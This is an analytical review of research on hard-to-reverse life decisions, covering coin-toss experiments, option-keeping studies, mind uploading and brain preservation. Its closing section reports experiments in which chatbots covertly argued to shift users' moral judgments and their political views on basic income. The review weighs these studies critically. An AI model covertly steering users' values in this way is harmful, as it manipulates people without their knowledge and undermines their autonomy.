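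The gap looks more like a mistake for someone who has been thinking about leaving her boyfriend for three years and expects to learn nothing new in the fourth. Levitt's volunteers were also slower than they expected to be. Before the coin toss, they put their chance of making the change at 42 percent on average. Fewer than that had made it after two months, but the shortfall had disappeared by six months.

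His advice is also riskier when a change is hard to undo. People who quit a job can usually find another, and some couples get back together. The volunteers tossed 415 coins to decide whether to have a child, and the estimated effects on happiness were negative but too uncertain to support a conclusion. The timing is a bigger problem, since a woman who conceived because of the coin wouldn't normally have given birth by the six-month follow-up.

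### Liking what you can't return

People who are afraid of making a mistake often look for a choice they can reverse. Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, found that being able to reverse a choice can make people like what they chose less. They taught a photography course to Harvard students, each of whom made two prints and had to give one up. They told some students that the rejected print would go to England straight away, and others that they could swap the prints during the next few days.

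Over those days, the students who couldn't swap came to prefer the print they had kept more strongly than the students who could swap did. The difference was still there about eleven days after the printing session, when nobody could swap any more. Only one student swapped. The researchers also asked other students to predict how they would feel, and these students didn't expect being able to swap to matter.

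The main comparison involved only 25 students. They knew the rules before they chose, so those without a second chance may have chosen more carefully. Gilbert and Ebert therefore ran a second experiment, in which 60 people ranked nine art posters and could take home either their third or their fourth choice. Only after choosing did they learn whether they could exchange it within a month. Fifteen minutes later, those who couldn't exchange their poster had moved it up their ranking by about 0.7 places on average, while those who could had barely moved it. This comparison involved 29 people, 12 of whom had taken the poster they ranked lower, so the rankings were only a rough guide to what they liked. When the researchers described both versions to another 89 people, 66 percent preferred the one that allowed exchanges.

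Gilbert and Ebert's explanation is that people find ways to be pleased with what they can't change, but keep looking for faults in what they can. Someone who buys a tiny sports car and can't return it may decide that it feels like a space capsule. If they have a month to return it, they may keep noticing how cramped their knees are.

This complicates trial periods. Suppose that wondering whether to go home spoils the nurse's three months in Auckland a little, so that the share of people who enjoy them falls from 80 to 60 percent among those who would settle there, and from 30 to 20 percent among those who wouldn't. The trial is then worth 0.4 × 0.6 × 60 − 0.6 × 0.2 × 50 − 3 = 5.4, down from 7.2. It's still worth doing, but a mediocre three months with a return ticket may be a slightly unfair test of living there. The teacher in the convent had the opposite problem, because her trial might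 make her like the life too much.

The experiments also give another reason to be wary of contentment after a permanent change. If people like a poster more after fifteen minutes because they're stuck with it, some of the satisfaction people feel after sterilisation may have the same cause. It would be rash to choose a permanent option because one expects to come to like it, except perhaps when both options are fairly good, as the posters were. Gilbert and Ebert say that being able to change one's mind may help when a dreadful mistake is likely, as with a job or spouse one knows little about.

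### Paying to keep doors open

People may also keep an option they have no use for. Shin and Ariely (2004) tested this in *Keeping Doors Open* with a computer game that had three rooms, each behind a door. Players had 100 clicks. Clicking inside a room paid a few cents, and moving to another room used a click but paid nothing. For some players all the doors stayed available, but for the others any door they ignored shrank with every click and vanished after fifteen.

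In the first experiment, with 157 players, all three rooms paid 3 cents a click on average, so the best plan was to pick one and stay there. Players whose doors never shrank switched rooms 7.5 times on average and gave up 8 percent of what they could have earned. Players whose doors could vanish switched 16.7 times and gave up 14 percent.

Some switching was sensible, because the players had to discover what the rooms paid. But the threat still increased switching in a second experiment, in which some players had practised and others knew that all the rooms paid the same on average, and in a third, in which some players paid an extra 3 cents for each switch.

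In the fourth experiment, some players could bring back a vanished door, and one group could do so for free. That group had no reason to visit a door just to save it, yet its players switched about 10 times, compared with 6 for players whose doors never shrank. Shin and Ariely conclude that people cared more about avoiding the loss of an option than about the flexibility it gave them. Little money was at stake (14 percent of the first game's earnings is about 40 cents), and people may be more careful with a career.

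Other researchers have repeated the basic result. Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (2009), in *When to Walk Away*, used nine options and found that people gave up the poor ones more readily when they were easier to tell from the good ones. Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014), in *Foraging for Alternatives*, had 63 students in Göttingen play slot machines in imaginary casinos. In a casino with supposedly steady payouts, the threat of losing rooms raised the average number of switches from 5.5 to 8.9. The increase was larger when the students had heard that a machine's payouts would fall the longer they played it.

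Neth and colleagues argue that this is a sensible habit, because people can seldom be sure that the option they have chosen won't get worse. That is a fair reason to keep up a few old friendships after emigrating, but it doesn't easily explain why Shin and Ariely's players used clicks to protect doors they could restore for free, or why the students in Göttingen also switched more under threat when they had heard that the machines improved with use.

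In the economic models, an option is worth keeping only if someone might use it. The couple who keep a spare bedroom in case they want a child may be paying for a real possibility, or they may have ruled out a child years ago and dislike the thought of giving up the room. They could ask whether they would still pay the extra rent if they could give up the room and get it back at any time for the same rent. If they would, they are paying for the comfort of not giving it up, which some people may think is worth the money but which isn't option value.

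McCoy and Ullman (2019), in *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents*, suggest that dread of closing off futures makes big decisions agonising. Their example is Penelope in the *Odyssey*, who can't decide whether to wait for her husband or marry one of her suitors. She has only two options to compare, so the amount of thinking required can't explain the difficulty. They also point out that most people in an earlier study enjoyed imagining outlandish, life-changing choices that they didn't have to make. They haven't tested the explanation, but it fits the way people put off a choice they could make just as well today.

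Suppose the nurse would feel this dread on the day she sold her house, and that it would lower the value of going now from 16 to 10. If she expects to learn nothing new, waiting a year only postpones the dread, and she loses the year as well. So she should consider the dread when deciding whether to go at all, but it gives her little reason to go later. People who dread a decision can easily mistake the relief of postponing it for a sign that they need more time.

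### Expecting to stay the same

Someone who plans around her own future preferences has to predict how much they will change. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson reported studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some said how much their personality, values or tastes had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much these would change in the next ten. At every age, people expected less change over the next decade than people ten years older reported for the past one.

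If this is right, the teacher will probably underestimate the chance that the convent will leave her unwilling to go home, and the man with the AI assistant will expect to keep loving the choir. But the study compared different people, and the older ones may have exaggerated how much they had changed. The researchers checked the personality results against a survey that had tested the same adults twice, roughly a decade apart. The predicted change was smaller than the measured change there too.

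A more serious problem is that they measured the size of a change without its direction. Suppose a man rates the importance of religion to him at 5 out of 10, and thinks he's equally likely to rate it 3 or 7 in ten years. If he has to give one prediction, 5 is the sensible answer, so he appears to expect no change. Ten years later he rates it 7 and correctly reports a change of 2. He seems to have underestimated how much he'd change, though he expected a change of exactly that size. Comparing the predictions with repeated tests has the same problem, and it also makes people who answer a little carelessly seem to have changed even if they haven't.

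One smaller study in the paper avoids the difficulty about direction, because anyone who expects their taste in music to change, in whatever direction, should offer less to see their current favourite band years from now. On average, people said they would pay $129 to see that band in ten years' time, but only $80 for a concert that week by their favourite band of ten years earlier. The payments were hypothetical, and favourite bands are very different from core values. I think people probably underestimate how much they'll change, but the study doesn't give the teacher a reliable figure for correcting her estimate.

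### Does it matter what it feels like?

Paul's argument about parenthood assumes that people decide whether to have a child mainly by considering what it would be like. Reuter and Messerli (2018) tested this assumption in *Transformative Decisions*. They asked 53 childless people, recruited online, to rate six considerations in that decision from 0 to 10. Talking to their partner averaged 8.7, costs 8.3, their goals in life 7.9 and imagining what parenthood would feel like 7.7, though the differences among these four weren't statistically significant. Being open to change and reading about the pros and cons were rated lowest.

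Reuter and Messerli then converted the ratings into shares of the decision. Suppose a woman gives her partner's wishes a weight of 0.4, money 0.35 and what parenthood feels like 0.25. If her partner wants a child and money favours neither side, having a child scores 0.575 and not having one scores 0.175, before counting the feeling. Even if parenthood would feel dreadful, that could add only 0.25 to the second score, so she can decide without knowing what it feels like. The feeling would need at least half the weight to rule out deciding this way whatever the other considerations were, and in the survey it got 17 percent.

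With six considerations, though, any that people rate about as highly as the rest will get about a sixth of the weight, or 17 percent. Someone who rated the feeling at 10 would have had to give the other five an average of 2 or less for it to reach half, so the survey could hardly have come out in Paul's favour. Talking to a partner and reading are also ways of learning things, including what parenthood is like, so they don't compete with the feeling the way money does.

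Reuter and Messerli also estimated that the other considerations would settle the choice about 65 percent of the time. They treated each consideration as wholly for or wholly against having a child, and every combination as equally likely. But people seldom agonise when everything points the same way, so those who do are more likely to be among the other 35 percent, for whom what parenthood feels like could decide the matter.

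Paul herself co-wrote a reply, *Evaluating Transformative Decisions* (Chituc, Paul and Crockett, 2021), which argues that people give little weight to what they can't judge. For example, someone who knows nothing about diamonds will choose by size, though he would care about clarity if he could assess it. The researchers gave the same questions to 100 childless adults under 41 and got the same ranking. They then asked the participants to imagine spending 24 hours in a possible future as a parent and returning with vivid memories of it. Seventy-six said they would go, and 91 percent of those said they would pay. The median price was $150, though a few offers of up to $10 million pushed the average to $137,450.

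Among people who leaned towards having children but weren't certain, 96 percent would take the trip through time, compared with 47 percent of those who were certain they didn't want any. This counts against the idea that people simply wanted to travel through time, though Chituc and colleagues acknowledge they haven't ruled it out. They propose asking parents about a second child, because parents already know what having a child is like and should be less interested in the trip.

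People do seem to want to know what parenthood is like, and a low rating may partly reflect the difficulty of finding out. That doesn't mean the knowledge would decide the matter for them, and $150 isn't much to pay for information that could determine how they spend the next twenty years. The imaginary trip might not be neutral either, because a day as someone's mother could be enough to make a woman love the child and miss them afterwards, even though the child doesn't exist.

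### What happiness scores leave out

Most of these experiments involved choices that people could reverse or that hardly mattered, such as picking a poster, which would not affect anyone's deepest values. Levitt's volunteers faced real decisions, but he measured the results mainly by asking how happy they were and whether they thought they had chosen correctly. Two months later, those who had made an important change were much more likely to think they had chosen correctly, even when he used the coin toss to isolate the effect of the change.

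Answers like these can be unstable even when nobody's life has changed. McCoy and Ullman describe an experiment in which researchers asked some people whether they would pay $10 to hear their professor read poetry, and others whether they would go if they were paid $10. The first group later found the reading more appealing. People seem to have formed their opinion of it on the spot, whereas the economic models assume that they have preferences before anyone asks.

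A permanent change of values adds a different problem. Suppose a devoted hospital doctor rates her happiness at 7. She quits to trade shares, comes to think that patients were mostly a nuisance, and rates her happiness at 9. The gain of 2 may be real, though she might have considered the change a disaster beforehand. Researchers could spot cases like hers by having volunteers write down their hopes before the toss, as the teacher could before entering the convent. The doctor's happiness rating would rise even though she had met few of the hopes on her list.

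## Mind uploading: thought experiments, wagers and surveys

No human has ever had their mind uploaded, so nobody can ask uploaded people how happy they are, as Levitt asked people six months after they had quit their jobs. The woman of sixty who is considering the brain scan has to rely on thought experiments, calculations with guessed probabilities, and the opinions of people who have never faced the choice.

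### Flies and a cubic millimetre of human brain

Researchers who want to emulate a brain have to record what its neurons do as well as map how they connect. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, nobody has yet recorded 90 percent of any animal's neurons individually at the same time. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its connections is about a cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the whole, and people fully checked only 104 of its neurons. In recent work on young zebrafish, mapping cost about $100 a neuron, and at that price mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

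Fruit flies have had the most publicity. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to groom itself and then ate. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that a model of the fly's brain steers the body, while separate software, trained to imitate real flies, moves the legs. The brain model largely leaves out learning, hormones and states such as hunger. In the Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, supporters of brain emulation objected to calling this an upload, because an upload would have to carry the memories of one particular fly and this was a generic model.

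In September 2026, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced the largest brain map so far, which covers a male fly's whole central nervous system. The map contains 166,691 neurons (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*). People online soon had virtual flies playing video games, so Mineault (2026) explained in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". A wiring map gives the number of connections between two neurons, but not how strong each connection is or how long a signal takes to cross it.

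Mineault adds that wiring is much the same from fly to fly, but learning shapes much more of what a mammal's cortex does. A general map of the human brain would therefore be of little use to the woman, because she doesn't want an emulation of a typical sixty-year-old.

Companies can already make a chatbot that talks like a particular person. ChinaTechNews' *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026), a repost of a survey by MIT Technology Review, lists such "mindclones" as available only in unconscious form. The 2025 report on brain emulation illustrates the difference between a chatbot and an emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood event that wasn't in the diary, the model would probably make up a memory, whereas an emulation would remember the event or report that it had no memory of it.

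### Three procedures

Chalmers compares three ways of uploading, and the woman would face a different decision with each.

Destructive scanning, which the woman has been considering, is the closest to what laboratories do now, when they cut a dead animal's brain into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them. She could not try it first or reverse it, and afterwards only the emulation, or whoever controlled the computer, could end its life. The emulation would also need someone to keep the machine running. Rita Leggett lost her implant after the company that made it ran out of money, which suggests what could happen to the emulation.

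Scanning that leaves the original alive is further off, because scanners that don't damage the brain can't pick out single neurons. Its appeal as a trial is that the woman could walk home afterwards, but it would also create a second being who remembered walking into the clinic and might not want the trial to end.

Gradual replacement would take months or years. Each step might be reversible if the surgeons kept the removed tissue alive, and the woman could stop whenever she liked. But her brain would be increasingly artificial as she decided whether to stop, so this trial, like the teacher's stay in the convent, might change the person judging it. Once the last of the tissue was gone, the change would be as permanent as a destructive scan.

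Chalmers thinks that if the woman survived the scan and was still sitting in the clinic, the emulation wouldn't be her. A pessimist can argue from this that she wouldn't survive a destructive scan either, since killing her can hardly turn somebody else into her. An optimist can start from gradual replacement. If surgeons replaced 1 percent of her brain each month with parts that did the same job, she would presumably survive the first month, and it's hard to say which later month would kill her. So she would still be there after a hundred months. It's hard to see why doing it all in an hour should make a difference, and a destructive scan then looks like a very fast replacement.

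Both arguments are persuasive, but they contradict each other about destructive scanning. Some philosophers avoid the contradiction by holding that the emulation is her as long as nothing else has a better claim to be her. Oddly, this means she survives as an emulation only because the technicians destroyed her brain. Chalmers leaves open whether people would survive destructive scanning. He is reasonably confident that they would survive gradual replacement, which he considers the safest method.

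Small doubts about each step can add up, though. If each month carried an independent 0.5 percent chance of ending her, she would have about a 61 percent chance of surviving all hundred months.

She might also not notice anything going wrong. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that someone's consciousness could fade away while she reasoned normally and insisted that nothing had changed. Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, thinks this might well happen. He compares it to having Alzheimer's disease and an electronic assistant that supplies forgotten names without the patient knowing it is there. In the same way, she could go on doing everything she used to do while less and less of her mind remained. If Agar is right, she would have a hundred chances to stop the gradual replacement but would see no reason to.

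### A bet against Kurzweil

Agar avoids the dispute about identity by treating uploading as a bet. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects people to move their minds into computers and become enormously more intelligent. The philosopher John Searle thinks a computer can't understand anything just by running a program. He imagines himself in a room with an English rule book that tells him which Chinese characters to pass out in reply to the ones passed in. People outside believe the room understands Chinese, but he doesn't know a word of it. He thinks computers also shuffle symbols without understanding them.

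Agar argues that a 20 percent chance of Searle being right, or even less, makes it irrational to upload. Kurzweil admits that science alone can't settle questions about consciousness, so there is some chance that he is wrong. Someone might be confident enough to argue for Kurzweil's side in public and still put that chance at 20 percent. If Searle is right, uploading is a new way to commit suicide, whereas if Kurzweil is right, people who refuse still have their lives, along with any improvements that doctors can make to a biological brain.

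We can check this by putting numbers on the woman's choice. Suppose dying now is worth 0 to her, a successful upload is worth 100, and the life she keeps if she refuses is worth R. Let q be the probability that the emulation would be conscious and would be her.

| | The emulation is conscious and is her (probability q) | It isn't (probability 1 − q) |
|---|---|---|
| She has the scan | 100 | 0 |
| She refuses | R | R |

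The scan has an expected value of 100q, so she should have it only if q is above R/100, where R is the value of the rest of her life without it. If she is healthy and the rest of her life is worth 60, q has to be above 60 percent. If she is dying and has a few bad months left, worth 2, anything above 2 percent is enough. If doctors can offer her centuries of healthy biological life, worth 90, q has to be above 90 percent.

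So a 20 percent doubt doesn't settle the matter by itself. With q at 80 percent, she should refuse only if R is above 80. Agar's argument depends on R being that high, and he gives two reasons to think it will be.

The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey expects that new treatments will eventually extend people's lives by more than a year for every year that passes. Agar thinks this is easier to achieve than uploading and so will probably happen first, in which case few of the people offered an upload will be ill. He accepts that if uploading comes first, uploading could be rational for someone with terminal cancer.

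His other reason is that a much larger prize isn't worth proportionally more to most people. If a successful upload were worth 1,000 instead of 100, the healthy woman would need a q of only 6 percent. But Agar thinks most people would rather have a one in ten chance of $1 million than a one in a thousand chance of $100 million, though the two are worth the same on average, because the first million buys most of what they want. A long, healthy life with a better memory would likewise satisfy most of people's current desires.

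He also fears that becoming so intelligent might change what people care about. Parents would be as horrified to learn that they will stop caring about their children as to learn that they won't be able to protect them. Judging by her present preferences, the woman might therefore decide that life as a brilliant emulation with no interest in her family would be worse than twenty more healthy years. In that case, R is above 100, and she should refuse even if she is certain she would survive.

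### Who fills in the table

In an essay on the IEET website, John Danaher restates the wager as a comparison of expected utilities and points out that the argument depends on the premise that refusing has the higher expected utility. He also describes an objection from the philosopher Neil Levy. Most people would take £1 million for certain over a 1 percent chance of £150 million, but someone who already had many millions might prefer the gamble. By the time anyone can upload, people may already have very long lives and improved brains, which would put them in the rich person's position. Levy says that Agar assesses the risk from the position of these future people, who have so much to lose, but assesses the benefits from ours, since we would be satisfied with so little.

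Agar had considered the rich gambler, and replied that we have to decide about uploading in advance and can't take up the point of view of people we haven't become. That is true of us, but the people who are offered an upload won't have to imagine their own point of view. Levy is right that the same person has to supply both R and the 100. This shows that we don't know what their table will look like. It doesn't show that they should upload, because a person who has centuries of healthy life also has a high R.

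Danaher says the wager applies only to copying a brain, but Agar's paper also covers the step in a gradual replacement at which electronics take over from neurons as the main support of a person's mind. Agar has no objection to replacing peripheral parts, such as those that process what we see, but he would stop before the parts that people consider essential to their conscious experience. Gradual replacement therefore lets the woman take some of the benefits without risking her life, but she has to know where to stop.

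### A dying patient with nothing to lose

*Should You Upload Your Mind?* (Gäb, 2023) begins with a patient on the last day of life, the kind of person Agar makes an exception for. A man offers to scan the patient's brain and upload it to a server for a small fee.

Gäb wants to know only whether he himself would still be there afterwards, not whether someone would have his memories and character. Suppose a cable between your brain and another person's replaced all your thoughts with copies of theirs. You would see the flower they see and feel what they feel about it, but the experience would be yours. Gäb calls this quality of belonging to a particular subject the minimal self. No one has a theory of what it depends on, so no one knows whether a scan would preserve it. He still answers the patient "Probably yes", since the patient has nothing to lose.

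In the table, this patient has an R of 0, and the scan is worth 100q, which is more than 0 however small q is. This depends on the 100 being positive. If life as an emulation would be worth −100, the scan is worth −100q, and the patient should refuse it however small q is. So a dying person can set aside the debate about consciousness and identity, but has to judge whether the new life would be worth living, which Paul thinks nobody can do beforehand.

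Suppose uploading gives a dying patient a 90 percent chance of a life worth 100 and a 10 percent chance of a life worth −1,000, in which the emulation suffers for centuries and can't end it. The average is −10, so the patient should refuse. If the emulation could always switch itself off, the worst life would be worth only slightly less than 0 and the average would be about 90, so the patient should accept. A dying person should therefore ask the person offering the upload who can end the emulation, and worry less about whether they can prove that anyone survives. Even if the emulation were somebody else, its suffering would be a good reason not to create it.

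### Asking the copy

Suppose a clinic could scan the woman without harming her. She has a copy made, waits a month and asks the copy how it is. It tells her that it is happy, that its back no longer hurts and that it is certainly her.

To see what she has learned, she can split q into the chance that the scan captured her mind accurately, the chance that an accurate emulation would be conscious, and the chance that a conscious one would be her if the clinic destroyed her brain. If she starts with 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, q is their product, 0.2. She can check accuracy by asking about things she has never told anyone, which a chatbot trained on her diary would get wrong. If the copy passes, she might raise the first figure to 0.95, which makes q 0.38. If the rest of her life is worth 30, this changes her decision from refusing to accepting.

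Nothing the copy tells her can raise the other two figures. Agar points out that if Searle is right, the machine will still carry out the equivalent of introspection and sincerely report that it is conscious. Gäb expects his upload to remember his past and feel like him whether or not he is still there. The copy's conviction that it is her doesn't help either, because it has that conviction even while she is alive and sitting opposite it, and would have it after a destructive scan too.

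If the copy is conscious, though, its report is the best evidence anyone could get about life as an emulation, because it started out with her preferences. She should give more weight to what it says in the first month than in the twentieth year, when it may be content for reasons she would find appalling.

### The copy who won't be switched off

The woman may have planned to switch the copy off at the end of the month, and the copy will remember making that plan. But it could easily change its mind, because she made the plan expecting to go home, whereas the copy would stop existing.

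If the copy is conscious and competent, it should be able to overrule an earlier decision as any competent patient can, so a form the woman signed before the scan doesn't entitle anyone to switch the copy off. The form is unlike the Ulysses contracts that protect people during mania, because the copy's judgement hasn't failed and the form wouldn't protect it from anything.

Before she signs, the woman should imagine waking up as the copy and hearing that the trial is over. If she wouldn't accept that, she shouldn't plan a trial that ends that way. The clinic could pause and store the copy, which is kinder than deleting it, but the copy would run again only if someone wanted to restart it.

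So a scan that does no damage to her brain isn't fully reversible, since it may create a person she can't decently get rid of. In that way it is like having a child, except that the copy has her memories. Agar worries that copies could go on improving while biological humans stayed much the same. He doubts that any social arrangement between the two groups would last, and the copies might then have the power to decide who lives.

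### Waiting until later

A healthy woman who likes the idea of uploading doesn't need to do it now. Suppose she puts q at 30 percent. At age 60, the rest of her life is worth 60, so she should refuse. At age 82, it may be worth only 25, so she should accept. Engineers will probably also have improved the scanners by then. She gains from waiting even though it won't tell her what it is like to be an emulation.

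Waiting is also risky. She could die suddenly, or develop dementia, which would destroy the memories she wanted the scan to save. If she were diagnosed early with Alzheimer's, she would have to choose between giving up some good years to be scanned soon and losing more of herself before the scan.

People may also change their minds while they wait. The MIT Technology Review survey describes a computer programmer with a degenerative muscle disease who volunteered for a surgeon's plan to move his head onto a donor's body. He later withdrew and got married.

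Brain preservation looks like a way to go on waiting after death, since technicians would preserve the brain so that people in the future could emulate or revive it. In 2018 MIT Technology Review's *A startup is pitching a mind-uploading service that is "100 percent fatal"* described the company Nectome, which expected the procedure to feel exactly like physician-assisted suicide to its customers. Twenty-five people, including Sam Altman, had paid a $10,000 deposit to join the waiting list. Costandi (2026) writes in *Afterlife* that the company still doesn't provide the service. In *Less Dead*, however, Nectome claims that its method preserves every synapse in the body and keeps it stable for hundreds of years in the cold.

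Paying the deposit was a real way of deferring the decision, since it was refundable and cost the depositors only the use of their money, but having the procedure isn't. As Brooks puts it in *Time Traveling Refugees*, "Then you are dead and embalmed, and you wait." Future scientists may discover whether a computer can be conscious, but the woman won't be able to act on the news. Strangers would decide for her, much like the doctors applying Margo's document, so she ought to write down her reasons, such as not wanting to live as an emulation that can't switch itself off.

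Declining brain preservation is as irreversible as choosing it, because an untreated brain soon decays. Advice to avoid irreversible steps therefore doesn't help someone about to die. In *Killed by Bad Philosophy*, a supporter of preservation imagines people a hundred years from now asking why their grandparents had this technology and rejected it.

### What the experts would bet

*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists, and 70.5 percent agreed that the brain stores long-term memories mainly in the pattern and strength of connections between neurons. The respondents didn't agree on which features matter or how fine the detail has to be, which someone preserving a brain would need to know. Kendziorra works for the European Biostasis Foundation, so the survey team had a stake in the subject.

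*Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* reports an October 2025 survey of 334 American doctors. The researchers asked them to imagine an elderly patient whose brain was preserved within minutes of a cardiac arrest and was intact down to its synapses. The doctors then estimated the chance that the brain still held enough information about memory and personality to make revival possible, even in the distant future. Their median estimate was 25.5 percent. The researchers also asked more generally whether preservation could allow some form of revival, which 27.9 percent of the doctors found plausible and 47 percent found implausible.

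These are educated guesses about an ideal case, since few doctors study how brains store memories. Direct evidence comes from tiny worms with about 300 neurons, which scientists froze and revived, and which still showed behaviour they had learned beforehand. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* cautions that nobody has independently repeated that experiment, and that it is still unresolved whether preserving a brain's structure is enough to preserve memory.

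Even so, a dying woman can use the doctors' figure of 25.5 percent for a rough calculation. If she puts the chance of anyone ever reviving her at 20 percent, and the chance that the revived person would be her at 50 percent, q is 0.255 × 0.2 × 0.5, or about 2.6 percent. If the new life would be worth 100, preservation is worth about 2.6 to her. That is better than nothing if she has the procedure after she dies and can spare the money.

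Preservation may not be worth dying sooner for. When the doctors considered patients who choose both preservation and medical help to die, 44.3 percent supported starting the procedure before the patient's heart stops, and 28.8 percent opposed it. An early start might save more of the brain. But if the woman's last month is worth 3 to her, she shouldn't give it up, even if waiting would ruin the brain completely.

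### Who approves

Psychologists have studied what people think of uploading. In 2018 Michael Laakasuo and colleagues reported that people who knew a lot of science fiction tended to approve of it, and people easily disgusted by sexual matters tended to condemn it. Other research has linked approval to fear of death. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* reports a survey of 1,007 people, which found the least approval among those who believed in a soul or an afterlife and also felt strongly that their lives mattered.

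Some of these attitudes fit the woman's table. Someone who thinks souls can't be copied has a q close to 0, and someone who expects an afterlife doesn't value death at 0. Disgust is harder to fit in, although a person may simply care about keeping a human body. The surveys measured moral approval of a technology that doesn't exist, and people can approve of a neighbour's upload without wanting one themselves. The surveys also recorded attitudes at a single time, so they can't show whether losing one's faith, for example, would make anyone keener to upload.

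Opinion would probably shift quickly if emulations existed. Kurzweil expects emulations to make people laugh and cry, and to get angry with anyone who doubts that they are conscious. Agar replies that a machine's ability to convince people is no more a sign of truth than a subprime lender's. If Searle is right, the emulations will be just as charming without being conscious, and their friends and relatives will sign up for the scan because of conversations with them.

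## AI assistants: measured effects on users' values, and proposed limits

Unlike the woman considering the brain scan, who would at least know the day she had to decide, the man with the AI assistant is never asked whether he wants to care less about the choir. When he subscribes, he decides only whether to pay for help with his messages and plans.

The man has capacity and nobody is pressuring him, but he lacks the information that the rules for medical consent require, because the company can't tell him which of his values will change, or whether any will. A surgeon who knew that little about an operation couldn't ask a patient to consent to it. Like a psychotherapy patient, he in effect consents again each time he comes back, but this renewed consent protects him less and less as his preferences change.

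On the other hand, people start friendships, jobs and newspaper subscriptions knowing just as little, and these also change what they care about. People generally don't expect to sign a consent form before subscribing to a newspaper. Whether an assistant needs more safeguards than a newspaper depends on how strongly it changes people and how long the change lasts, and researchers have started to measure both.

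### Five minutes with a persuasive chatbot

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight small wrongs were on a scale from 1 to 9. In one, a teacher hit a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. After rating each act, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again. For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act and covertly tried to change the rating. For the other four, it chatted about something harmless, such as whether cats are better than dogs. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts again.

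The chatbot was instructed to argue for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. At exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. Only 26 of the people who came back had given any rating that led it to argue for strictness.

| Average rating | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
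| Neutral chat (the same 47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |

The chatbot seems to have shifted ratings in both directions, and the shifts seem to have lasted two weeks. But because it pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, regression toward the mean could produce the same pattern. Suppose a hundred people all think, on the whole, that an act deserves a 5, but on any given day half of them happen to say 4 and half say 6. The chatbot argues for leniency with those who said 6 and for strictness with those who said 4. Two weeks later, each person is again equally likely to say 4 or 6, so both groups now average 5. Both seem to have followed the chatbot, though nobody's opinion has changed. The neutral row in the table can't rule this out, because it combines high and low ratings, whose movements cancel out.

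Teng and colleagues tried to rule out regression to the mean by splitting the neutral ratings into high and low as well. Neither half changed significantly over the five minutes of conversation, while the ratings the chatbot had argued about did, so regression probably doesn't explain the immediate effect. Over the next two weeks, however, the high neutral ratings fell significantly, which Teng and colleagues accept is regression, while the ratings the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. They take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted. The gap between the two sets of ratings also narrowed, because the high neutral ratings fell towards the lowered ones. Some of the effect may well have survived, but the claim that it grew stronger over the two weeks looks poorly supported.

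Another weakness of the study is that people had 13 seconds to give each rating, and the neutral chats weren't about the act at all. Five minutes of thinking about a case may change a snap judgement regardless of which side the chatbot takes. A chatbot that discussed the act without taking sides would have been a better comparison.

Participants found the two kinds of chatbot equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues conclude from this that participants hadn't noticed the manipulation, but someone can like a chatbot and still notice that it keeps taking the other side.

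The chatbot also probably didn't change anyone's moral values. The same people became more lenient about some acts and stricter about others, whereas a change in general outlook would presumably have moved their judgments in one direction. The chatbot had only a weak effect on how much punishment they thought the wrongdoers deserved.

### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

Outside a laboratory, a persuasive chatbot can make its case only when the subject comes up. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built an assistant and gave it to 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, randomly chosen participants got an altered version. For eight weeks, it argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when a conversation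 offered a natural opening. Everyone else kept the ordinary version, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The eight weeks of hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread), while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. Velez and colleagues calculated from these figures that, in a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted support by 21 percentage points. The hidden arguments would have shifted it by about 1 point, which could easily be chance.

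The main reason is that basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the altered assistant had heard any argument about it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's assistant, but 40 percent still never heard one. When the subject did come up, the assistant usually devoted about 54 words to it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

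The researchers asked one of their questions every week and saw no sign that the effect was building up. If 0.034 were the start of a steady drift, it would add up to about 1.1 standard deviations over five years, a very large change. People whose usual conversations gave the assistant the most openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those who gave it the fewest, but moved no further. The effect looked larger, at about 0.1, among people who had given the assistant an opening in the last day before the final survey. This hints that the effect wears off, but the researchers defined this group after the fact, so it may differ from the others in other ways.

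In a side experiment during the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which praised it to some and gave others a balanced view. The praise moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and about 60 percent of that effect (0.101) remained three weeks later.

Users of the altered assistant were also slightly more likely to say that it was trying to persuade them and slightly less willing to keep using it, so a company that quietly campaigns through its assistant risks losing customers.

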